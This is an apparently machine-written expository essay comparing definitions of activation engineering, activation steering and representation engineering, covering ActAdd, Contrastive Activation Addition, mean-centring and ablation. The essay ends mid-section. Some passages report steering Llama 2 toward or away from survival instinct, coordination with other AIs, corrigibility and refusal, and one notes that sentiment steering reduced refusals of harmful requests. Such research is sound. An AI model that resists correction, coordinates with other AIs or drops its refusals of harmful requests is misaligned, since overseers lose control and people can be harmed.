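A model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so finitely many prompts are possible, and they can produce only finitely many activations at a given layer. These activations are isolated points in a continuous space with thousands of dimensions, so shifting one by a random vector will almost surely give an activation that no prompt can produce.

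Real steering vectors are not random, because researchers compute them from the model they steer. In principle, this relationship could make a steered state coincide with a natural one. Mishra and colleagues therefore prove a second result for vectors computed as differences of means. If each of the two sets of example prompts has at least two members, the probability that a steered state matches the state for another prompt is zero. The probability is over the model's random initial weights, and the proof assumes that its MLPs use smooth functions of a certain kind. They also show that if somebody designs a vector to force a match at one position, the match almost surely breaks at the next.

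The requirement of two prompts on each side leaves out ActAdd, which uses one. This is more than a technicality. Suppose the user's prompt happens to be the negative contrast prompt itself, padded in the same way, and c = 1. Then

$$h^- + 1 \cdot (h^+ - h^-) = h^+,$$

and the model predicts the next token exactly as it would for the positive prompt. ActAdd can therefore produce a state that a prompt also produces. With almost any other prompt, or with the coefficient of 5 that Turner's team used for "Love" minus "Hate", the counting argument still makes an exact match very unlikely.

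The theorem is about internal states, and different states can lead to the same behaviour, as with the written instruction and the added vector in Cai and colleagues' lowercase experiment. Mishra and colleagues sometimes write as if no prompt could produce the steered behaviour, but the proof does not establish that. They also searched for matching prompts in three models. An algorithm that normally recovers a prompt from its activations found no match for the steered activations, and the closest prompt it could construct did not reproduce the steered responses. Putting many worked examples before the question did not reproduce them either. These results are some evidence that prompts cannot produce the steered behaviour, but they do not rule out prompts that were not tried.

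Turner and colleagues make a related argument about behaviour, using the example of a model trained to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. The model may have learned both eloquence and mathematics, but because no text in its training data combined them, there may be no prompt that makes it write eloquent mathematical prose. Changing its activations might make it use both abilities at once. The argument is plausible for a pure imitator, but less so for current chat models, which developers train further to follow instructions. Turner and colleagues present it as a suspicion and do not test it.

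### Soft prompts

The reply to the objection works well for ordinary prompts but much less well for soft prompts. Mishra and colleagues' counting argument does not apply to soft prompts, because the learned vectors in a soft prompt can vary continuously. In Llama 3.1 8B, a soft prompt of 20 vectors has 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 adjustable numbers, while a steering vector for one layer has 4,096. The theorem does not establish whether some soft prompt could reproduce a given steered state.

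The test for direct manipulation does not settle the matter either, because the result depends on whether one regards the embedding as the model's first intermediate state or as its input. A soft prompt gives the first layer vectors that did not come from the embedding table, so by that measure it is an intervention. But it does not replace anything the model computed, and nobody edits the values from the first layer upwards.

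Researchers classify soft prompts differently. Turner and colleagues treat them as interventions on token embeddings, a category separate from activations, while Braun and colleagues cite work on soft prompts under prompt engineering. Token embeddings are hard to separate from activations even within ActAdd. When Turner and colleagues tested the wedding vector at every layer of GPT-2-XL, it had an effect at the first layer. A vector recorded before the first layer is the difference between two sets of token embeddings, and adding it there changes the embeddings of the user's prompt. By their own classification, ActAdd at this layer intervenes on token embeddings rather than activations.

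Prefix tuning is hard to classify. It resembles soft prompting, but it optimises fixed activations for a few extra positions at every layer, not just at the bottom. The upper layers therefore receive values that no lower layer produced, so prefix tuning directly manipulates intermediate states. The 2023 post describes it as optimising fixed activations, but the 2024 paper groups it with soft prompting under token embeddings.

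The broad definition avoids these inconsistencies if it specifies where activations begin. If they begin with the output of the first layer, the definition excludes soft prompts and ActAdd applied before the first layer, but includes prefix tuning. If they begin with the embeddings, it includes all three. Both choices exclude ordinary prompts. The first choice fits the usual treatment of soft prompting as a kind of prompting, and the only ActAdd setting it excludes works less well than layer 6.

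## The narrow definition: adding vectors to the forward passes of a frozen model

In the related-work section of the ActAdd paper, Turner and colleagues describe activation engineering more narrowly than in the abstract. They write that it involves creating vectors that change the output text as desired "when added to the forward passes of a frozen LLM". Both this sentence and the abstract's broad wording have been in the paper from the first version, of August 2023, to the fifth. The two definitions do not cover the same methods. For example, zeroing an attention head to change a model's output meets the abstract's definition but not the narrower one, because it does not involve making or adding a vector.

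A table in the same section fits the narrow definition. It sorts steering methods by how researchers obtain a vector and by whether that vector changes the weights or the activations. Every method in the table uses a vector, and the methods in the activations column make up activation engineering.

The narrow definition covers more than the formula h + αv with a fixed v. Turner and colleagues cite the Plug-and-Play Language Model for their definition, and that method uses a classifier to compute a new change for every text. The vector can also be found by gradient descent instead of taken from recorded activations, as in a method the paper covers in its next paragraph.

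Other papers describe "activation steering" in similar terms. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) explains it as "adding vectors into the activations of a model at inference time". Barez and colleagues write that it "generally refers to" methods that add vectors to intermediate activations, usually in the residual stream. These descriptions support a narrow definition of activation engineering only if the two terms mean the same thing.

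Both papers also use broader wording elsewhere. Jorgensen and colleagues say in their introduction that activation steering typically makes "inference-time modifications to some activations". Barez and colleagues, under the same heading as their definition, describe a method that uses a nonlinear function to map activations into another space, shifts them there and maps them back. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) also uses both wordings, with "adding vectors or features" in its abstract and "intervening on hidden representations" in its background section. Researchers seem to write "adding" for a particular technique and "modifying" for the field as a whole.

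### A shared formula and a shared assumption

The best argument for the narrow definition is that the methods it covers have a lot in common. The vector, its strength, the layer and the token positions completely describe any intervention of the form h' = h + αv. Three methods from 2023 show how these four settings vary.

| | Vector comes from | Layers | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActAdd | one contrast pair | one | usually the first few |
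| Contrastive Activation Addition | hundreds of contrast pairs | one | all those after the user's prompt |
| Mean-centring | a dataset and a sample of general text | one | the last |

An experimenter can combine the vector from one row with the positions from another to test which accounts for the difference in results. This swap isn't possible with a zeroed attention head, because it has no vector to exchange.

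These methods also rely on the same assumption about models, the linear representation hypothesis. In Jorgensen and colleagues' wording, many high-level concepts that people can interpret are "represented linearly as directions in the residual stream". In symbols, an activation is then roughly a weighted sum,

$$h \approx \sum_k a_k f_k,$$

where f_k is the direction for concept k and a_k is how strongly the text expresses it. Adding αf_1 raises a_1 by α and leaves the other weights alone, whatever the text is about. If this is right, it explains why one vector can work on many different prompts.

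The assumption could easily be false for some concepts. Suppose a model stored the four seasons on a circle, with spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). Turning spring into summer would require adding (−1, 1), but turning summer into autumn would require adding (−1, −1), so no single vector could turn every season into the next. Barez and colleagues cite recent work that steers along curved shapes for similar reasons.

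Some of the evidence for linear directions predates current language models. Arithmetic on word vectors captures some relations of meaning, and simple linear classifiers can read many properties from a model's activations. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) provide more evidence in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They plotted activations for answers that refuse a request and answers that comply. In the 7-billion-parameter chat model, the two kinds separated visibly at layer 10 but not at layer 9. They also measured how closely the activation at each token of a reply aligned with their refusal vector. In a reply about hacking a friend's Instagram account, the activations pointed along the vector at "I cannot help" and in the opposite direction at the words describing the hack.

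Successful steering is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it looks. By the approximation in the first section, a small addition changes a score by about α∇ψ(h)·v, so any vector that points partly along the gradient will raise the score, even if the model stores the concept in some tangled way. Barez and colleagues accept steering as evidence that a direction influences behaviour, but not as an explanation of the mechanism, since the added vector may affect several features at once or work through an unintended pathway.

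### How researchers obtain the vectors

Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) extends ActAdd from one contrast pair to hundreds. Panickssery and colleagues take a multiple-choice question, for instance whether the model consents to being changed so that it uses more slang, and append "A" to one copy and "B" to the other. One letter stands for the behaviour they want and the other for its opposite. They record the activation at the letter in both copies, subtract, and average over the dataset D:

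$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c_p,\,c_n)\in D} \big[a_L(p, c_p) - a_L(p, c_n)\big].$$

Here p is the question, c_p and c_n are the two answer letters, and a_L is the activation at layer L. The paper appeared at a conference in August 2024 with its first author listed as Rimsky, so later work often cites it as Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024).

Averaging is meant to reduce noise. If each pair's difference is the intended direction plus independent noise, the average over 400 pairs has a twentieth of the noise of a single pair (√400 = 20). Averaging doesn't remove anything that all the pairs share. If the desired answer were always "A", the vector would also contain the difference between the letters A and B, so each letter has to be the desired answer equally often.

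Barez and colleagues write the formula as the difference of the averages, which equals the average of the differences. The pairing therefore doesn't affect the arithmetic, but it puts the same questions on both sides so that their content cancels.

Mean-centring is for cases without an obvious opposite. There is a natural opposite to love, but not to fantasy stories. Jorgensen and colleagues describe each activation from a target dataset as

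$$x_i = \alpha_i f + b + \nu_i,$$

where f is the target direction, b is an offset that all the model's activations share, and ν_i is noise that averages to zero. The mean of many such activations approaches αf + b, with α the average of the α_i. They estimate b by averaging activations over a sample of general text, and subtract it:

$$v = \mu_{\text{target}} - \mu_{\text{training}} \approx \alpha f.$$

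The offset can be large. If f is (0, 1), b is (10, 0) and α is 1, the uncentred mean is (10, 1), which points almost entirely along the offset. Jorgensen and colleagues saw this in GPT-2-XL. They extracted vectors from fantasy, science fiction and sports stories and listed the five tokens each vector pointed towards most strongly. Without centring, all three lists were the same: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". With centring, the fantasy list began with "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical", and the sports list included "victorious" and "cheering".

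Centring also helped with steering. In one experiment, they averaged activations from prompts that show examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and added the average to GPT-J to make it do the task without examples. Over six tasks, the best accuracy with centring was 45.7%, compared with 29.2% at the same layer without it. Most of the gain came from two tasks, naming capitals and translating into French. Centring did not help at every layer, and the size of the offset did not predict which layers it would help.

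They also had GPT-2 Small continue toxic comments. A centred vector from loving texts lowered toxicity more than the uncentred vector or ActAdd's "Love" minus "Hate" vector did. The researchers suspect that ActAdd's subtraction works partly by removing the offset. In the 2023 discussion of ActAdd, a commenter had suggested a similar explanation and then withdrawn it. These results make that explanation more plausible, though they come from averages over datasets, not from single words.

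A third recipe uses principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. In the form that Ye and colleagues test, the set consists of the differences d_i between positive and negative examples, after subtracting their mean d̄:

$$v = \arg\max_{\lVert u\rVert = 1} \sum_i \big(u\cdot(d_i - \bar d)\big)^2.$$

Subtracting d̄ would remove the target direction completely if every pair differed by exactly the same amount along it, so this recipe works only if the pairs differ in how strongly they express the property. The formula also can't distinguish v from −v, so someone has to check which one produces the behaviour. Other researchers apply the analysis to the activations themselves, as *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* describes. If the gap between positive and negative examples is the largest source of variation, the result is close to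 the mean difference.

The weights of a linear probe can serve as a steering vector too. A probe is a simple classifier that estimates from an activation whether the text has some property, for example by

$$P(\text{property}\mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w\cdot h + c)}}.$$

The steering vector is then w. A probe is trained to tell two groups apart, not to reproduce the typical difference between them. Suppose a property raises two of the activation's numbers by 1 each, but the second number has a hundred times the variance of the first for unrelated reasons. The mean difference is (1, 1). For bell-shaped data, an ideal probe would have weights proportional to (1, 0.01), because the second number is nearly useless for classification. According to Panickssery and colleagues, Inference-Time Intervention, a 2023 method for making answers more truthful, uses probes to select which attention heads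 to change and the difference of means as the direction.

The contrast can also be between two models. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studies how narrow fine-tuning can cause bad behaviour in unrelated domains. It runs the same prompts through a base model and a copy fine-tuned on a narrow task, averages the differences in activations, and adds the result to a model's residual stream. The weights of the model that receives the vector don't change, so this still fits the narrow definition.

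### Contrastive Activation Addition on Llama 2

Panickssery and colleagues tested CAA on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2, a 2023 model family. They chose seven behaviours that matter for safety, including sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts), corrigibility (accepting correction) and myopic reward (preferring a smaller reward now to a larger one later). They held back 50 questions per behaviour for testing.

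They first added the vector at one layer at a time, with multipliers of +1 and −1. The effects were strongest around layer 13 in the smaller model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the larger one. The scores below are for the larger model at layer 13. Each score is the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour. The prompt is a written instruction to show that behaviour.

| | Vector subtracted | Neither | Vector added | Prompt only | Prompt and vector |
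|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Myopic reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

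For six of the seven behaviours, adding the vector raised the score and subtracting it lowered the score. For sycophancy, the score fell in both cases. Panickssery and colleagues therefore overstate the result for this model at this layer when they write that CAA can consistently steer the multiple-choice results for all the behaviours.

The vector alone beat the prompt alone for four behaviours, and combining them gave the highest score for five. But the researchers acknowledge that better prompts were possible. Braun and colleagues later found that the advantage of steering over prompting disappears in larger models, so these figures may have little relevance to current ones.

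The test questions had the same format as the ones that produced the vectors. Free text is a harder test. For that, the researchers asked GPT-4 to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly each of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers showed the behaviour, though some of the published averages are below 1. Adding the vector raised the average for myopic reward from 1.65 to 4.38 and for corrigibility from 2.82 to 4.70, while the average for refusal stayed at 4.62. Larger multipliers had stronger effects but made the text worse.

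Fine-tuning the model on the same multiple-choice questions, without any vector, gave higher ratings than the vector alone for five of the seven behaviours. For sycophancy, fine-tuning lowered the average rating from 0.58 to 0, while the vector raised it to 1.26. The vector took under five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning took ten minutes on two.

To look for side effects, they used 570 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark covering 57 subjects. The unsteered 13-billion-parameter model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.63. With the various vectors added or subtracted, the average was between 0.57 and 0.65.

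Two further results bear on the assumption of linear directions. A vector from layer 13 also worked at other layers, and at some earlier ones it worked better than at layer 13, though the effect dropped steeply around layer 17. Vectors from the base version of Llama 2, which had not been trained for chat, also steered the chat version. Both results would be surprising if the vectors were just artefacts of one layer or one round of training.

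Panickssery and colleagues criticise ActAdd for working inconsistently across behaviours and prompts, and attribute CAA's precision to its larger dataset, but their main experiments don't include ActAdd. CAA also adds its vector at many more positions, so a comparison would have to separate the effect of averaging over more data from the effect of position.

### Which activations to subtract

Ye and colleagues kept the additive formula and varied only the activations used to build the vector. The source text contained an instruction to show the target behaviour, an answer that showed it, or both, and they used either the activation at the last token or the average over all tokens. They steered three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to mention a given thing (such as cats or coffee), adopt a style, refuse, or talk nonsense. Another language model judged whether each answer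 showed the target behaviour and was still readable. The table gives average success rates.

| Source text | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

Each figure uses the best layer and strength found in a search, so it shows what a source can achieve under favourable settings. The ranking also varies between models. For Qwen2.5, averaging over the instruction and answer did slightly better (0.527) than using the last token of the instruction (0.506). But answers without the instruction did worst in both columns, although a common method averages activations over such text.

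Their explanation is that the useful activations come from the moment just before the model produces the behaviour. To steer towards dogs, they use an unfinished sentence such as "Before bed, I like to settle down with my", preceded by an instruction and examples that make "dog" the obvious next word. The activation at the last word contains the preparation for "dog", but also everything else the model needs to finish the sentence. They therefore subtract the activation for the same ending without the material before it:

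$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h_\ell(c_i \oplus t_i) - h_\ell(t_i)\big].$$

Here c_i is the instruction and examples, t_i is the unfinished ending, ⊕ joins the two texts, and h_ℓ is the activation at the last token. They call this "tail subtraction" and report that it works better than using the positive examples alone or an ordinary contrast.

These results complicate the linear picture. If "dog" had a single direction, the activations just before and after the word should both lead to roughly that direction. But a vector that marks what the model has already said may work poorly for making the model say it again. The implications for CAA are less clear. Ye and colleagues group it with the recipes that use an instruction and an answer, but CAA's answer is a single letter, which Llama 2 usually goes on to justify. The activation at that letter may therefore both reflect the choice and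 help produce the justification.

### The problem of head ablation

The main difficulty for the narrow definition is that it excludes ablation, which adds no vector. Turner and colleagues write that ablation "can also be seen as activation engineering" only a paragraph after the definition.

One could try to describe ablation as an addition. Each head writes a vector o_j to the residual stream, and zeroing the head turns the stream m into

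$$m' = m - o_j,$$

which is the same as adding −o_j. But o_j is different for every text and token, and if such vectors count, so does any change whatsoever, as the first section showed. A defender of the narrow definition can't exclude ablation just because its vector varies, though, since the vectors of the Plug-and-Play Language Model vary too. A better distinction is that a classifier creates those vectors to bring about a chosen change in the output, whereas ablation removes whatever the head happened to write. This fits the words "creating vectors" in the related-work sentence, but it leaves ablation outside the definition, and Turner and colleagues include it.

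The most convincing reply is that the sentence describes the typical case and was never meant to set a boundary. It uses the verb "involves", which doesn't have to cover every case. Carpentry involves cutting wood, but someone who glues a chair together is still doing carpentry. Similarly, people use "can also be seen as" to introduce an unusual member of a class. On this reading, the paper doesn't contradict itself, because the abstract defines activation engineering while the related-work section describes the usual practice.

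The reply successfully defends the paper, but it also means that proponents of the narrow definition can't cite the paper as an authority. They have to show that the definition is useful. The methods in this family share a formula and an assumption, which are good reasons to want a word for them, but the family already has one. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* calls it "steering vectors" and places it within the larger field of activation engineering. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) similarly treats the "additive intervention" as one way to modify the residual stream. If "activation engineering" meant only adding vectors, it would duplicate these terms, and researchers would need a new name for the class that also includes ablation.

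## How the term overlaps with activation steering and representation engineering

Turner's team introduced the term "activation engineering" in 2023, and Zou and colleagues introduced "representation engineering" later that year. Some researchers use the two terms interchangeably. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis from June 2025 that was released as a preprint in February 2026, treats them as equivalent and credits one to each team. The fourth version of the ActAdd paper also treated them as equivalent, giving "representation" in parentheses as an alternative to "activation". Turner and colleagues removed the parenthesis in the fifth version, but this is only weak evidence that they changed their minds.

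### Reading a concept and controlling it

Zou and colleagues presented representation engineering as a top-down alternative to mechanistic interpretability, which involves reverse-engineering a network from its single neurons and circuits. They instead look for patterns across large populations of neurons that correspond to a concept such as honesty. Their framework consists of reading, which locates the model's representation of the concept, and control, which changes that representation to change the model's behavior.

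The basic technique for reading is Linear Artificial Tomography. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) describes it roughly as follows.

1. The researcher collects stimuli, which are texts that differ in how much of the concept they contain.
2. She puts each one into a template. It begins "Consider the amount of honesty in the following", then gives the text, and breaks off after "The amount of honesty is".
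3. The model runs on every filled-in template, and she records the activation at the last token, where the model is about to name an amount.
4. She subtracts the activations in pairs and applies principal component analysis to the differences, which gives a direction v. A linear probe trained on labelled examples can take the place of this step.

The component of a new activation along v then serves as a measurement of the concept. Up to this point, nobody has changed anything in the model. To manipulate the representation, Bartoszcze and colleagues give the formula

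$$R' = R - \frac{R\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v,$$

which removes the part of the activation R that lies along v. With R = (3, 1) and v = (0, 2), for example, R·v is 2 and ‖v‖² is 4, so the formula subtracts (0, 1) and leaves (3, 0). They print it in their chapter on reading, although an operation that overwrites the model's state clearly belongs to control.

### What the synonym adds and what it hides

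The broad definition of activation engineering covers only control, which means modifying activations. Someone who monitors a chatbot's honesty by projecting its activations onto v doesn't change them, so the definition excludes her work. But if activation engineering and representation engineering are synonyms, then she is doing activation engineering, and so were Panickssery and colleagues when they compared each token of a reply with their refusal vector.

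Most steering needs some reading first, so it makes sense to count ActAdd's recording and subtraction as part of the method. But a direction that is good for reading a concept may be poor for controlling it, and using one name for both makes this easy to overlook. Wehner and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Durmus and colleagues that the contexts in which a sparse autoencoder feature is active do not always predict the effect of turning it up. Wehner and colleagues also count seven papers that compared ways of calculating a vector from contrasting activations. The plain difference of means performed best in six of them, ahead of probe weights, even though probes are trained to detect the concept.

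Steering along a direction can also change more than the concept the direction measures. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that Zou and colleagues made a model refuse fewer harmful requests by steering it towards positive sentiment, an effect they could not have predicted from a sentiment reading.

Wehner and colleagues note that others call their subject activation engineering or activation steering, but they prefer "representation engineering" because changing a model's weights can also control its representations. For example, LoRRA, one of Zou and colleagues' methods, trains an adapter, a small set of additional weights, to imitate the effect of adding a vector. If that reason is sound, the names aren't synonyms, because only "representation engineering" covers methods that change weights.

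Some work also fits the broad definition of activation engineering without counting as representation engineering. Wehner and colleagues define representation engineering as techniques that manipulate a model's representations "in order to control its behavior with regard to a concept", and they require researchers to first identify how the model represents that concept. Suppose a researcher zeroes one attention head after another until a model stops swearing. Her work meets the broad definition because she has modified activations at inference time to control the output. But she has not identified any representation of swearing, and working component by component is closer to the bottom-up approach that Zou and colleagues offered an alternative to.

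### The taxonomy of Wehner and colleagues

Wehner and colleagues collected more than 130 papers and describe the methods in them as pipelines with two steps. The first step takes a model M and a set of texts S and returns a "concept operator" o, an object that stands for the model's representation of the concept c:

$$RI(M, S) \to o^c.$$

The operator is usually a vector but can be a matrix, or a matrix and a vector together. A concept can be nearly anything that people understand, including a behaviour, a task, an entity, a piece of knowledge or a personality trait.

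They distinguish three ways of finding the operator, including "input reading" and "unsupervised feature learning". In input reading, researchers feed the model texts related to the concept and calculate the operator from the resulting activations, as in ActAdd, Contrastive Activation Addition and Linear Artificial Tomography. In unsupervised feature learning, researchers first find many features and then work out which of them matches the concept, as Templeton and colleagues did with Claude 3 Sonnet.

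"Output optimisation" starts from the answers that people want. Bi-directional Preference Optimization (BiPO), for example, uses gradient descent to find a vector that makes preferred answers more likely when added to the activations and less likely when subtracted. The vector is chosen for its effect on the output, so it need not resemble the model's own representation of anything. Even within representation engineering, then, there can be almost none of the reading that makes up the first half of Zou and colleagues' account.

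The second step applies the operator, and here Wehner and colleagues separate two kinds of steering function:

$$F^a(a_\ell, o^c_\ell) \to a^c_\ell, \qquad F^w(w_\ell, o^c_\ell) \to w^c_\ell.$$

An activation steering function F^a turns the activation a at layer ℓ into a steered activation a^c. A weight steering function F^w turns the layer's weights w into new weights w^c, which must produce the steered activation from any output of the previous layer, written w^c(a_{ℓ−1}) → a^c. Unlike F^a, which has to run on every new input, F^w runs once.

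The condition on F^w explains why Wehner and colleagues put both kinds in one field, since both produce a^c. That condition alone would admit nearly all fine-tuning, because new weights always produce new activations. The concept operator is meant to exclude ordinary fine-tuning, but the survey also includes some training methods that don't use one. Wehner and colleagues accept that methods which train weights towards desired outputs lie on a spectrum between representation engineering and fine-tuning.

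They also call the line between the two kinds of function "blurry". An MLP finishes by multiplying its inner values z by a matrix W and adding a constant vector b, the bias. Adding a steering vector to its output gives

$$(Wz + b) + \alpha v = Wz + (b + \alpha v),$$

so the model computes the same thing whether the software adds αv during each pass or somebody adds it to the bias once. This holds only if the addition happens at every token position, because the bias is the same everywhere. ActAdd usually changes just the first few positions, and no new value of b could reproduce that.

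Wehner and colleagues cover only methods that keep part of the original representation, so they leave out activation patching, in which a researcher replaces an entire activation with one recorded from another run. The broad definition of activation engineering has no such restriction, so it would include patching when it is used to control the output.

### A second survey and the assumption of linearity

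Bartoszcze and colleagues also divide representation engineering into two steps, but they treat reading as more independent of the other step. They distinguish three kinds of things one can read: concepts, which are static properties such as truthfulness; tasks, which are particular user queries; and functions, which are dynamic properties such as writing correct Python code or answering in Spanish. In their view, reading can even predict overall performance and detect harmful versions of black-box models. If so, part of representation engineering doesn't require access to activations, and "activation engineering" would be a poor name for that part.

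The two surveys disagree most over linearity. Bartoszcze and colleagues write that representation engineering "is built upon" the linear representation hypothesis, and they expect steering and linear probes to become unreliable if the hypothesis fails. Wehner and colleagues attribute that assumption to the early work. They include methods that treat concepts as fuzzy clusters or curved surfaces, and report that non-linear operators did better in the few direct comparisons, though in one case they reduced the model's capabilities more. They caution that the field lacks unbiased comparisons between methods, so these results are not strong evidence that non-linear methods are better, but they do show that researchers do representation engineering without assuming linearity.

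Bartoszcze and colleagues find much more support for the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, that some features are linear, than for the strong form, that all are. Their description therefore fits the most popular methods but doesn't mark the limits of the field. The broad definition of activation engineering doesn't mention linear directions, and zeroing an attention head doesn't require a linear direction.

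### Activation steering

Activation engineering overlaps more closely with activation steering than with representation engineering, because both terms refer to changing activations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* places steering methods at a level between activation engineering and steering vectors. These methods apply any learned function from activations to activations.

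The middle level is useful because the choice of function involves a trade-off. A constant shift can be estimated from little data, but it may not be able to represent the change needed. A more flexible function could, but in thousands of dimensions it may fit the few training examples and fail on new text.

Like Jorgensen and colleagues, Wehner and colleagues use "activation steering" in both a narrow and a broad sense. They write in their introduction that they cover other methods "in addition to Activation Steering", including some not based on vectors, which suggests the narrow sense. But their formal activation steering function can be any operation on activations. In either sense, "steering", unlike "engineering", implies that someone wants to move the output in a particular direction.

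### Interventions made to learn how a model works

The 2024 master's thesis *Towards Interpreting Language Models* classifies causal mediation analysis as part of activation engineering, although researchers use it to study a model rather than steer it.

The general idea of mediation analysis is to measure how much of an effect passes through one component. Take the prompt x, "The nurse said that", and a changed prompt x', "The man said that". Let y be the probability that the model continues with "she", and let z_j be the output of attention head j. The total effect of changing the prompt is y(x') − y(x). The indirect effect through head j is

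$$IE_j = y\big(x,\, z_j(x')\big) - y\big(x,\, z_j(x)\big),$$

where the model reads the original prompt both times, but in the first term head j has the output it would have had for the changed one. With invented figures, suppose that "she" has a probability of 0.6 after the first prompt and 0.1 after the second. If overwriting head j lowers it from 0.6 to 0.5, the indirect effect is −0.1, a fifth of the total effect of −0.5.

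The overwriting changes the output, but the researcher is testing whether the head contributes to the bias on this prompt, not trying to make the model write "he". An indirect effect of zero would answer her question just as well, since it would mean that the head plays no part. For someone trying to steer the model, the same result would mean that the method had failed.

Other interpretability experiments do aim at a particular output. In 2022, Li and colleagues trained probes to read the board state from the activations of Othello-GPT, a model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. A probe can pick up information that the model doesn't use, so they tested whether the model uses the board state by using the probes to edit it in the activations. The test depended on getting the model to predict a move that suited the edited board, and the predicted move changed as expected.

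An intervention's immediate aim can differ from the reason for pursuing it. Li and colleagues aimed to change the output in a way they had specified beforehand, so their edit fits the phrase "in order to control", whatever they hoped to learn. In causal mediation analysis, researchers don't specify the output beforehand, so the method counts as activation engineering only under definitions that don't require an aim of control.

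*Towards Interpreting Language Models* contains a method meant both to diagnose a model's faults and to correct its output. GPT-2 Small does poorly on "The largest coral reef system in the world is located off the coast of", although it can complete the sentence when the prompt names the Great Barrier Reef. The thesis traces such failures to attention heads that retrieve the wrong information, and then injects "The Great Barrier Reef" into the model's activations at layer 9. This raises the probability of "Australia" by 189%, nearly tripling it, but a relative gain doesn't show whether "Australia" became the most likely continuation.

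### Ten definitions compared

The table lists ten definitions of the three terms. "Yes" means the wording itself requires the feature, and a dash means it does not.

| Date | Source | Term | Inference time | Addition | Frozen weights | Aim of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Blog post by Turner's team | Activation engineering | – | – | – | yes |
| Aug 2023 | LessWrong tag page | Activation engineering | – | – | – | – |
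| Aug 2023 | Turner and colleagues, related work | Activation engineering | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2023 | Jorgensen and colleagues | Activation steering | yes | yes | – | – |
| Apr 2024 | *Towards Interpreting Language Models* | Activation engineering | – | – | – | – |
| 2024 | Templeton and colleagues | Activation steering | yes | – | – | yes |
| Oct 2024 | Turner and colleagues, abstract | Activation engineering | yes | – | – | yes |
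| 2025 | Wehner and colleagues | Representation engineering | – | – | – | yes |
| 2025 | Bartoszcze and colleagues | Representation engineering | – | – | – | second step only |
| June 2025 | *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* | Both, as synonyms | yes | – | – | yes |

Only two of the ten definitions require addition, and only one mentions frozen weights. The second figure is misleading, because all the definitions of activation engineering and activation steering concern changes to activations, which implies frozen weights even when the definition doesn't mention them. Wehner and colleagues' definition does not imply them, and LoRRA, which trains an adapter, meets it. The thesis that treats the names as synonyms defines them by the modification of activations "during text generation", which would exclude LoRRA from the field that Zou and colleagues named.

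## Does the change have to be an addition?

One can write any change F to an activation h as an addition, h' = h + (F(h) − h). *Why Steering Works* (2026) describes both retraining and steering as ways of injecting a change Δh into the forward pass. A definition that requires "adding a vector" therefore excludes something only if the vector must be the same for every activation. That condition would exclude erasing a concept, clamping a feature, rotating an activation, and perhaps even adding a fixed vector on some texts but not others.

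### Six operations on two activations

Suppose each of a model's activations has only two numbers, and the direction r = (1, 0) represents positive sentiment. A favourable film review produces the activation (3, 1), and a lukewarm one produces (−1, 1).

| Operation | (3, 1) becomes | Shift | (−1, 1) becomes | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 2r | (5, 1) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Remove the r-component | (0, 1) | (−3, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
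| Clamp the r-component to 5 | (5, 1) | (2, 0) | (5, 1) | (6, 0) |
| Raise the r-component to at least 0 | (3, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Double the whole activation | (6, 2) | (3, 1) | (−2, 2) | (−1, 1) |
| Rotate by 90° | (−1, 3) | (−4, 2) | (−1, −1) | (0, −2) |

Only the first operation shifts both reviews by the same amount. Seeing this takes more than one activation, because adding 2r and clamping to 5 have the same effect on (3, 1).

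Adding a constant vector also preserves the difference between any two activations. The reviews' activations differ by (4, 0) both before and after the addition. Removal and clamping reduce this difference to zero, doubling makes it (8, 0), and the rotation turns it into (0, 4).

In the first four rows, every shift lies along r and only its size varies. These operations all have the form

$$h' = h + s(h)\,v,$$

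with a fixed vector v and a strength s that may depend on the activation. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, use this form to compare adding with capping. Doubling and rotating also move the activation in other directions, so no choice of s reproduces them.

A constant shift can approximate one that varies with the input. *First-Order Steering* (2026) fits a constant by least squares to the input-dependent changes over a set of sample activations, which amounts to averaging them. The average can be a poor substitute, though. The two shifts for removal average to (−1, 0), which turns the reviews into (2, 1) and (−2, 1). Both reviews still have a sentiment component, and the second one's has doubled in size.

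### Erasing a concept

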